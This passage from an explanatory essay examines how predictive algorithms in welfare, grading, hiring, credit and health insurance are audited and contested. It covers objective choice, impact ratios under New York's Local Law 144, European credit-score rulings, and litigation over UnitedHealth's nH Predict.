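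Only the Allegheny tool clearly fits their definition of predictive optimization, because it uses machine learning to predict a future event in someone's life. Smart Check comes close, although it looked for errors that already existed. Robodebt made no predictions, and Ofqual estimated grades for exams that never took place. Yet the last two did the most visible damage. Officials can evidently disguise a policy choice as a technical one without predictive optimization, as they did in Robodebt with simple arithmetic.

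As an alternative, Wang and colleagues point to the early distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. Officials put people into broad categories, such as health workers and older people, instead of ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. People could understand the categories and argue about them, and officials could give health workers priority partly to recognize the risks they had taken. Predictions still helped, since age was a good guide to risk. Broad categories work best when a few simple facts capture most of what matters, which may not be true of a call about a child.

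### Is fairness the wrong question?

Narayanan, one of Wang's co-authors, has since gone further. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) argues that it makes little sense to call an algorithm fair or unfair by itself. Fairness is a property of the whole arrangement of officials, rules, software and appeals, so a statistical test of the software reveals little about whether people are treated justly.

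Narayanan uses the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists showed in 2016 that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Even if they had found no difference, someone could still object to jailing people for crimes they have not committed, and no comparison between racial groups would answer that objection.

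He gives three reasons why correcting disparities often fails to help. Sometimes the institution is broken, and better software distracts from repairing it. Sometimes people have no real way to get an explanation or appeal. In other cases the dispute is political, such as how far a company should go to offset the effects of past discrimination, and experts have no special authority to settle it. Robodebt mostly fits the second case. Its income averaging would still have been unlawful if it had produced the same rate of false debts in every ethnic group.

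But Amsterdam's experience is a reason not to dismiss fairness tests. They showed that the first model was biased against foreigners and that the correction had not held up in practice. Without them, the city might have investigated the wrong people for years. Narayanan accepts that such measures can be used for diagnosis, provided that nobody mistakes passing them for justice. That weaker claim seems right, because the city needed to ask whether it should score applicants at all, as well as whether the algorithm was fair.

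Narayanan also draws on Charles Lindblom to explain why it is hard to agree on an objective in advance. Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract, and that they discover what they prefer only by choosing between specific policies. With software, they have to state the objective first. Ofqual had consulted the public, and most of the more than 12,000 respondents supported its aims, but support collapsed once pupils saw their grades. People had agreed that results should be comparable from year to year without having to consider that a particular pupil might lose a university place as a result. Ofqual might have learned this earlier by publishing invented cases like Rosa's and asking whether people would accept the outcomes.

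### Compared with the officials and rules it replaces

Johnson and Zhang point out in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022), a study of housing assistance and school funding, that listing a system's faults does not show that the alternative is better. They argue that researchers too often compare algorithms with human judgment, when American social programmes mainly use simple rules. Officials choose which characteristics deserve priority, group quantities such as income into categories, and rank the categories by hand.

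In housing assistance, the reasons for these rules often go unstated, and the rules have other faults too. Well-organised groups can lobby for high priority, and a household just under an income limit may get help while one just above it gets none. Johnson and Zhang think that predictive algorithms could reduce some of the resulting inequalities. Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test and improve the rules without switching to machine learning, and that well-designed formulas often predict about as accurately. Both arguments have merit, but formulas are a weak alternative if officials never test them.

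Many people may also prefer algorithms to existing methods. *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) found that parents rated algorithms as fairer than traditional methods for allocating school resources. The English exam results are a reason for caution about such answers, because people may judge a method differently after it has decided against their own child.

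Robodebt looks worse when compared with the reviews it replaced. Those reviews were slow, but an officer tried to establish what a person had earned before claiming that she owed money. In Amsterdam, Smart Check did no better than the city's caseworkers, so the city had little reason to adopt it. But dropping Smart Check did not make the caseworkers any fairer, and they still sent many people to investigators needlessly.

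The child-protection tools do better in this comparison. Before Allegheny County had a score, its staff searched records under time pressure and often reached different conclusions about similar families. In a 2019 evaluation commissioned by the county, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince found that the tool modestly improved decisions about which children to investigate, without increasing racial disparities. Better evidence comes from Colorado, where Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool. Hospital visits for child injuries fell by about 30% when staff could see the scores. This is a strong reason not to reject such tools outright, although the trial tested scores combined with staff judgment and its results may not apply to every county.

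Whether teachers' grades or Ofqual's model was the better way to grade the exams depends on the objective. Teachers' grades spared pupils like Rosa from a limit set by their school's past results. Ofqual's model did more to keep grades comparable with other years and to stop generous teachers from giving their pupils an advantage. Ministers had to choose between those aims, and it would have been better to debate that choice before results day.

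## What an audit can reveal about an objective

Ofqual announced what its grading model was for, but auditors more often have to work out a system's objective from whatever the organisation will hand over. They can compare the system's scores with a better measure of what it is supposed to find, submit altered applications, rerun its choices under a different objective, or work backwards from its past decisions to the values that would justify them.

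### Comparing scores with an ideal target

For this comparison, the auditor needs people's scores, their groups, and a measure of the ideal target, which is what the deployer says it cares about. She checks whether the ideal target differs between groups among people with similar scores. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) states that patients with the same score should have the same true need, whatever their race. The health-cost product failed this test.

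To locate the fault, she can also compare the scores with the outcome the model was trained to predict.

| Do people with the same score have the same trained outcome? | Do they have the same ideal target? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model predicts badly for one group |
| Yes | No | The developers chose the wrong target |
| Yes | Yes | None that this test can find |

The playbook illustrates the first fault with an algorithm for blood oxygen levels. The algorithm addressed the right problem but worked poorly for Black patients, probably because its developers had trained it mainly on White patients. In its own work, the playbook's team found wrong targets far more often than this fault.

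The weak point is the ideal target, because the auditor has to choose and measure it. Carol, who misses specialist appointments, may have an undiagnosed illness. An audit that counted only recorded conditions would then underestimate how ill she is, and so how much the cost model disadvantages her.

### Paired tests with altered applications

A paired test requires much less access. The tester writes two applications that differ in one detail, submits both, and repeats this with many pairs.

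Suppose an auditor sends an employer's screening tool 200 pairs of applications, with one applicant in each pair living in a rich district and the other in a poor one. In 170 pairs, both applicants succeed or both fail. In the other 30, the applicant from the rich district succeeds 22 times and the one from the poor district 8 times. If the address made no difference, the auditor would expect a split of about 15 to 15, and a split at least as uneven as the one she found would occur about 1.6% of the time.

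Testers can also get hints about a model's target by altering applications. For example, a tester could add several late payments to Ana's loan application, all eventually settled with a fee. A model that predicts arrears should then rate her as a higher risk. If the lender instead becomes more willing to lend to her, its model may be predicting fee income.

But a system can pass every paired test on race and still burden one race more than another, as the health-cost product would have done. Paired tests also can't measure how many real applicants a rule affects, because the applicants in them are invented.

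### Rerunning the selection under another objective

In a rerun, the auditor keeps the same applicants and the same number of places, changes the objective, and looks at who gains a place, who loses one and what each version achieves. The health-cost and tax-audit studies both did this. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) did it for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997.

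PROGRESA paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, if they went to the doctor or sent their children to school regularly. Officials ranked households by a poverty score based on facts such as income, occupation and housing materials. For an evaluation, the programme picked 320 villages at random to join in 1998 and made 186 others wait until 2000. The researchers used a causal forest, the method from the Kenyan cash study, to compare the two sets of villages and predict how much each household would gain.

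They then asked which households officials would have chosen if they had cared about only one outcome.

| Objective | Who moves up the ranking | Consumption, compared with the actual ranking | School days missed per child per month | Sick days per young child per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ranking | – | – | 0.168 | 0.637 |
| School attendance only | Richer and smaller households | −0.3% | 0.140 | 0.647 |
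| Child health only | Indigenous households, slightly | −0.9% | 0.171 | 0.567 |
| Consumption only | Indigenous households, by a lot | +2.2% | 0.165 | 0.635 |

An official who wanted only to reduce absences would have had to favour richer families, even though the programme was meant to reduce poverty. People can therefore use the table to debate something more specific than whether the poverty score is accurate.

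A rerun requires outcome data for people the deployer did not select. Mexico's waiting villages and the tax agency's random audits provided this data, but a lender has no repayment records for the people it refused. An auditor who tries dozens of alternatives will find some that look better by luck, so she should test the best one on new data. A rerun can measure what the deployer gave up, but it doesn't show whether anyone there knew about the alternative.

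### Inferring values from past decisions

An auditor can also start with the ranking and ask what values would produce it. Suppose an agency ranks families for a grant by multiplying each family's expected gain by the weight it places on that family, and Sam's family ranks above Tess's. At least three explanations fit this result.

| Explanation | Expected gain: Sam | Expected gain: Tess | Weight: Sam | Weight: Tess | Result |
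|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's family will gain more | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 against 4 |
| Sam's family matters more | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 6 against 4 |
| Sam's family matters less but will gain far more | 10 | 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 6 against 4 |

Someone who saw only the ranking, or even the agency's final numbers of 6 and 4, could not tell whether the agency believed that Sam's family would gain more or simply preferred that family.

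Björkegren and colleagues get round part of this problem by taking the gains from the randomised trial. In their model, the value of helping a household is

value = w × (c + λ₁s + λ₂h + C).

- c is the predicted effect on the logarithm of consumption per person, so a 10% rise counts equally for a rich and a poor household.
- s and h are the predicted effects on school attendance and child health, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these count relative to consumption.
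- C is the value of including a household whatever the measured effects.
- w is the weight on that kind of household. It depends on income, household size, and the age, education and indigenous status of the head of the household.

The method then looks for the weights that make the official ranking most likely. For two households with values V₁ and V₂, the chance that the first ranks higher is

e^(V₁/σ) / (e^(V₁/σ) + e^(V₂/σ)),

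where σ allows for mistakes and for anything the model leaves out. With values of 6 and 4 and a σ of 2, the chance is 73%. The full calculation compares each household with all those ranked below it and multiplies the resulting probabilities.

The team applied this to 6,642 households that had at least one child aged five or under and another aged 6 to 16. The poverty score gave indigenous households 47% more priority than otherwise similar ones, but the ranking still implies a weight on them that is 11.7% lower. The payments raised indigenous households' consumption by more, so they would have ranked higher still if officials had counted everyone's gains equally. Given the standard error, the true reduction in weight could plausibly be from about 4% to 19%.

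The ranking also implies a weight that rises by 5.7% for each extra person in the household and falls by 0.14% for each 1% increase in income. The weight is 32.8% lower if the head of the household finished high school, but that estimate is very unreliable because only about one in 200 household heads had done so.

### Beliefs the trial cannot supply

Mexican officials built the score to identify poor households, not to predict who would gain most from the money, so the implied weights don't show that they cared less about indigenous people. If officials assumed that everyone would gain about equally, the extra priority they gave indigenous households reflected a real preference for them, even though the measured gains imply the opposite. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers may have been wrong about the effects, and suggest that officials who dislike the implied weights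 could change the policy.

The values a ranking implies can differ from those officials hold. The best estimate of the value this ranking implied for preventing a day of child sickness was negative, at −8% of a day's consumption, though no official wanted children to be ill. The estimate is imprecise, and the score was not designed around health. In 2021 the researchers surveyed 315 Mexican residents, who valued an avoided sick day at about 34% of a day's consumption. For most household characteristics, however, the weights residents stated were statistically indistinguishable from the implied ones.

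The results also depend on what the analyst includes. The method assumes the policymaker places no value on any outcome she leaves out. If officials favoured one race and she left race out, their bias could show up as a preference for people with a certain income. The method still works when she knows only who got help, not the full ranking, but the estimates become much less precise.

To separate the officials' beliefs from their preferences, an auditor would need a record of what the officials expected when they made the ranking, such as a forecast in an old planning memo. The ranking alone is not enough, even if it covers thousands of households.

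### What each kind of access adds

| Material | What an auditor can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Who gets what, and whether altering a detail changes the result | What the model predicts |
| Data | What the organisation recorded as success, and whose records are incomplete | Which outcome the developers used, and how |
| Code | The target variable, the loss function, the inputs and sometimes the cut-off | Why the developers chose them, and whether staff follow the output |
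| Design documents | Which alternatives the team considered and the reasons it gave | Whether those were the real reasons |
| Contracts and staff targets | Who gains or loses money from each decision | Whether the incentive changed any decisions |

Access to code is the best way to find out what a model predicts, but a contract can be more useful for finding out its purpose. Two companies might review treatment requests with identical software, where one earns $50 per review and the other earns a quarter of the cost of every treatment it refuses. A programmer who read all the code would find no difference between the two systems, but the contracts would show that only the second company profits from refusals.

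The code may not contain the instruction that matters. UnitedHealth used internal documents to make its forecast of rehabilitation days a target for case managers, so an auditor with only the program would have seen the forecast but not the target. An auditor can learn more from code when someone has written the objective into it in words, as Lavingia did in his instructions for finding "munchable" contracts at the VA.

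A contract has the opposite weakness, since it establishes a motive but not an effect. The auditor also needs the outputs to find out whether the second review company refuses more of the same requests.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain hiring or promotion tools must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

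The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects, divided by the share for the most selected group. In an example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants:

- Black applicants: 170 / 390 = 43.6%
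- White applicants: 412 / 797 = 51.7%
- impact ratio for Black applicants: 43.6 / 51.7 = 0.84.

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a disparity worth investigating. The city's law sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law also doesn't require employers to act on a disparity they find, though other discrimination laws still apply.

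If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. The audit would report a ratio of 1.00 because the two shares are equal, but an employer that interviewed only the top ten would interview no women.

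The auditor does not have to consider whether the target makes sense. Another of the department's examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". It scores 44.7% of women and 54.3% of men above the median, for a ratio of 0.82. The audit is complete once the auditor has calculated the same ratios by race and by combinations of race and sex, even if nobody has asked what "culture fit" means, who defined it or whether people who have it do better work. A tool that scored applicants at random would be useless for hiring, but its ratios would be close to 1 if enough people applied.

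The rules let auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found audits in which a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Most audit reports did use real data, but auditors may pool it from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. If that employer set a stricter cut-off than the others, the published ratios could be far from its own.

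### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* reports that nearly all the ratios in an earlier, smaller set were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%.

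Missing information makes all these figures less certain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected a of a group's n known applicants, and x people are unknown, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from

a / (n + x) to (a + x) / (n + x).

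The department's example includes 250 applicants whose demographic category is unknown. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170/640, or 26.6%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 420/640, or 65.6%. Dividing these rates by the White rate puts the impact ratio somewhere between 0.51 and 1.27, rather than at exactly 0.84.

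Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these are extreme cases. Under their assumption, 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. If applicants with unknown demographics had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure would be 28%.

### Employers that published nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students posed as jobseekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law, so these low counts don't prove widespread noncompliance.

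The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs a score and an interview equally is therefore exempt, while a competitor using the same software may not be. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool. An employer that publishes no audit may have no such tool, consider itself exempt, or have withheld an audit because it disliked the results. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is complying, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

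Employers also have a financial reason to withhold bad audit results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

In December 2025 the state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city depended on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to its hotline never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including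 written procedures for complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

### Are algorithms easier to examine than people?

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argued in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. Human decisions are ambiguous, so a court often struggles to establish whether anyone has discriminated. An algorithm's specificity also exposes the trade-offs between competing values.

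An auditor can have a model score 50 rejected women again in a second with one detail changed, such as their sex. A manager who has rejected 50 women cannot reconsider them as if they were men, and may not know her own reasons. The model's developers also had to name a target variable, which a hiring committee need not do. Researchers could measure the effect of the health-cost product's target because it existed as a column of data.

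But Kleinberg and colleagues make this conditional on "appropriate requirements" being in place. Without access and records, an outsider may know less about an algorithm than about a manager, who can at least be questioned. In New York, according to *Null Compliance*, employers and the auditors they hire usually lack direct access to the vendor's software and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the city's rules let auditors or standards bodies decide how an auditor gets access to the algorithm and what evidence she collects.

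The city also has trouble keeping track of its own tools. In another audit, the state comptroller noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI systems they use (City & State, August 2026). A city spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools.

Records can disappear, too. Gerchick and colleagues found employers and auditors posting each year's audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier one. Similarly, if a vendor retrains a model every month and keeps only the newest version, nobody can later rerun the decision about a woman rejected in March.

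Even with complete records of the software, the motives of the people who commissioned it can be as unclear as any manager's. An audit can prove that a model predicts cost, but finding out whether its developers wanted to save money or just had cost data available requires investigating the developers themselves. The algorithm narrows that investigation, because an investigator can ask why one team chose one target instead of why hundreds of doctors or managers decided as they did.

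Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place and keep old versions. This would preserve the impact ratios, but to examine the objective, the agency would also need the targets the developers considered and rejected, the date and reason for each change to the cut-off, and the vendor's payment terms.

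## Challenging a decision and challenging the objective behind it

An auditor can examine thousands of decisions at once, but someone a system has turned down usually starts with the decision about her. She can dispute the facts the deployer used, the inference it drew from them, or the objective it was pursuing. The lender refused Ana because of a 12% risk that she would fall more than 90 days behind, and she could dispute any of the three.

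| What Ana disputes | What she might argue | What would support her |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The unpaid phone bill on her record belongs to someone with the same name | A letter from the phone company |
| The inference | Her record does not justify a risk as high as 12% | Equally good models that give her a lower risk |
| The objective | The lender should care whether she repays in the end, even if she is late in winter | Reasons for caring more about final losses than about late payments |

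The lender can correct one record if Ana proves that the phone bill is not hers, but if she persuades it to predict final losses instead of arrears, it has to change the rule for everyone, and some people who would have got loans will be refused. This may be one reason most legal rights cover the facts and the inference but not the objective.

### Holding a deployer to its own standards

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to define exactly when a person should be able to get a decision reversed. They start with something the deployer cares about but cannot observe in advance, such as whether an applicant will keep up her payments. Let y be 1 if she will and 0 if she won't. The lender could then decide in three ways:

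- by the truth: lend if y = 1
- by the evidence: lend if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability that someone with her record keeps up, and τ is the cut-off
- as it actually does: lend if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the record the lender holds, mistakes included.

Ana's lender accepts a risk of up to 10%, so τ is 0.90. Its model puts her chance of keeping up with repayments at 0.88, so the lender refuses her. On this account, she has grounds to contest the refusal if the lender would have approved the loan based on either the truth or the evidence.

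A rejected applicant could challenge the decision by proving that her record contains a mistake and that the model would accept her without it. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data a deployer holds about them and test the model with other inputs.

She could also bring information that the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a winter job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the lender makes the best possible use of it. But the lender has no model that uses winter contracts, so Ana would have to persuade a member of staff.

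Finally, she could show that similarly accurate models give different results for her. Developers make some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start training, and different choices would have produced a different model of similar accuracy. Suppose the lender trains ten such models, and six output a refusal for Ana while four output an approval. Whichever answer is correct, at least four models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

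The disagreement between the models is a good reason for the lender to look at Ana's case again, but it does not prove that the refusal was a mistake. The four models in her favour could be the ones that are wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues are sceptical of the standard tools for explaining a model's output. Suppose such a tool shows that Ana would have got the loan if she had asked for $11,000 instead of $10,000. Refusing the smaller loan but approving the larger one looks absurd, so one of the two decisions is probably wrong, but the mistake could be approving the larger loan. The explanation therefore doesn't establish that Ana was wrongly refused.

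All of this evidence concerns whether the lender has met standards it has already accepted. Freiesleben and colleagues expressly set aside disputes about the standards themselves, such as whether a cut-off exposes too many people to false accusations. They do so because most disputes never reach a court, and a deployer is more likely to back down if someone shows that it has failed to meet its own standards.

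But suppose Ana would have fallen 100 days behind by the end of her first winter, then repaid everything with interest by the end of the third year. Her record was accurate and the model correctly predicted that she would fall behind, so she has no grounds to contest the refusal, even though the lender would have got all its money back.

If the lender advertises loans for anyone who will repay, she might still be able to argue that a model of late payments does not serve that aim. Critics of the health-cost product could argue the same way, because its stated goal was to predict complex health needs. This argument can challenge the choice of target variable only if the deployer has committed to an aim that the target fails to serve. A lender that openly says it wants to avoid chasing late payments has made no such commitment. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their account suits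 cases in which both sides want the same thing, and that in many real disputes they do not.

### Two European rulings on credit scores

In the case behind the SCHUFA ruling, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. When she asked about it, SCHUFA gave her a score and a broad outline of its methods. It kept the inputs and their weights secret, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

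The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that last argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the CJEU treated the score itself as an automated decision. Otherwise a gap in the law could have left OQ without an explanation of the score. The agency would not have had to explain it because the agency would not have counted as making a decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally would not know how the agency had calculated it.

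The GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions with serious effects unless the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. When such a decision is permitted, the person must at least be able to ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result.

The second ruling concerned how much a firm has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Yet according to the CJEU judgment, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of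 other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check Dun & Bradstreet's answer.

According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm alone is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

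These rights help people dispute facts and inferences. CK might discover that Dun & Bradstreet had the wrong address, or that her age had counted against her in a way the company could not defend. But the court suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, which is close to the kind of explanation that Freiesleben and colleagues consider too weak to overturn a decision. In their view, the GDPR arguably entitles people to more, including a chance to test other inputs and to learn how much equally good models disagree.

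An honest account of the "principles" should also disclose what a score predicts. Ana could then learn that her lender predicts arrears, and perhaps that another $200 a month in winter would have got her the loan. But the lender would not have to defend its choice of target, or tell her that she would have scored 4% under a different one.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also lets people ask a deployer to explain a decision it made using the output of a listed high-risk system, if they believe the decision significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right applies even when a member of staff makes the final decision.

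It is less clear when people can start using this right. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and essential services from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not cover. On paper, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

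However, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Until December 2027, a lender could argue that Article 86 applies to no system because none yet counts as high-risk. Whether a court would accept this argument is uncertain.

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, which generally covers a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Someone rejected by an old private system may have to rely on the GDPR instead.

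Even when the right clearly applies, Ana's lender could satisfy much of it by telling her that the model estimated her risk from her income and payment history, and that the estimate was above the limit. Article 86 does not mention the reasons for choosing that limit or for choosing the outcome the model predicts.

### Must a firm justify its objective?

None of these provisions requires a firm to justify its objective to everyone it scores, but some European rules come close to requiring this. The GDPR allows organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The CJEU emphasised in the SCHUFA case that a national law authorising automated decisions cannot set aside such requirements.

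A lender can meet this requirement fairly easily, since assessing credit risk is a specific and lawful purpose. Ana accepts that purpose but objects to a choice the lender made in pursuing it.

She might do better if the lender relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for using her data. The lender cannot use this basis if her interests or rights override its interests, so she could argue that her need for credit outweighs its wish to avoid late payments. But this test determines only whether the lender may use her data at all. If she won, the lender might have to stop scoring her, which would not get her a loan or a better target. The lender could also try to rely on a different basis that doesn't require weighing interests, such as needing the data for steps before agreeing a contract.

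European discrimination law makes it easier to challenge the objective. If a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the deployer must show that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Suppose again that most seasonal workers in Ana's region belong to one ethnic minority. The lender would then have to explain why it needed to predict arrears when a model of final losses would burden that minority less. If the seasonal workers were as ethnically mixed as everyone else, Ana would be just as badly off, but the lender would not have to give this explanation.

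### The records that a court opened in Minnesota

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose its aims even if no law requires it to justify them. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients and the estates of deceased patients allege that UnitedHealth let a program called nH Predict take the place of doctors. The program's forecasts of rehabilitation time became a target for staff. The judge dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims concern the insurance contract, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

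The court therefore has to decide who or what made the decisions, and need not decide whether the staff target was reasonable. The patients asked for a wide range of documents, and UnitedHealth called the request a "fishing expedition" in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company repeated that nH Predict only helps people plan care. It added that about 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but not refuse it, and that any case that might be refused goes to one of about 122 doctors.

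On 9 March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota granted some of the requests in *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026) and refused others.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Its development goals, its expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors' decisions | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
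| Money | Projected savings on care after a hospital stay, including those in papers about buying naviHealth | The overall value, revenue and profits of its businesses |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and doctors who make recommendations about this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and its members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

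The court also let the patients see policies from as far back as 2017, although UnitedHealth started using nH Predict in July 2019. It reasoned that a change in how the company trained, paid or disciplined staff when it adopted the program could be evidence.

Even without the source code, the patients can therefore look for the company's objective in its plans, savings forecasts and pay rules, where managers are most likely to have recorded it.

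But the court was deciding what was relevant to a broken promise about doctors. In a discrimination case, the code and data could matter much more. They could have helped here too. Without them, the patients cannot check whether nH Predict learned from earlier patients whose insurers had also ended their care too soon. If it did, its forecasts would tend to be too short, even if staff treated them only as advice.

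The court has not yet decided the merits, including whether UnitedHealth used the program to make coverage decisions. An order to produce documents does not establish what they will show.

### Home care in Arkansas

People can also challenge the way a public body adopted a rule. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm for deciding how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid should get. The algorithm used people's answers to an assessment to sort them into groups, each with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, as Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018.

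Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people whose hours the state had cut. The litigation exposed mistakes in the software, including one that miscalculated the hours of people with cerebral palsy. Correcting the software would help those people, but someone who lost hours because the formula worked as its designers intended would need a different argument.

The patients won mainly because the state had not properly notified the public of the change and invited comments. Arkansas's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system in 2017, and a judge barred its use in 2018. The courts did not rule on how much care a person with cerebral palsy needs, and the state was free to adopt another formula and later did.

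This still did more than correct individual cases, because the state had to let people argue about the method before using it. Such a victory is possible only where the law treats the algorithm as a public rule. Mulligan and Bamberger found that American agencies often buy algorithms as ordinary software, in which case the public may have no right to be consulted.

### The French benefits score

In October 2024, 15 organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International, asked France's highest administrative court to stop the national family benefits fund from using a risk score to choose which households to check for overpayments. La Quadrature had obtained the code for older versions of the score and found that low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised a household's score.

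The organisations argue that the system discriminates and breaks data protection law. Correcting a family's record would not answer this complaint, because the record may be accurate. The prediction may also be sound, because poorer families often receive benefits that depend on their changing incomes and so may well receive more overpayments.

The dispute is therefore partly about whether a higher chance of an error justifies more inspections of people who are already poor. The fund has a good reason to recover money it paid by mistake. But an inspection can be intrusive and stressful even for a family that has done nothing wrong, and a model that predicts overpayments does not take that into account. It also does not predict which families receive less than they are entitled to.

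### What successful appeals can prove

Most people who contest a decision use an ordinary appeal, and in American health insurance those who appeal usually win. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that private Medicare insurers fully or partly refused 7.7% of prior authorization requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

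It would be easy to conclude that about four in five refusals are wrong. But out of every 1,000 refusals, the figures are:

| What happened | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Nobody appealed | 885 |
| Someone appealed and at least partly won | 93 |
| Someone appealed and lost | 22 |

If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, the insurers made at least 93 mistakes. They could have made as many as 978, because the appeals alone don't show how many of the other 885 refusals were wrong.

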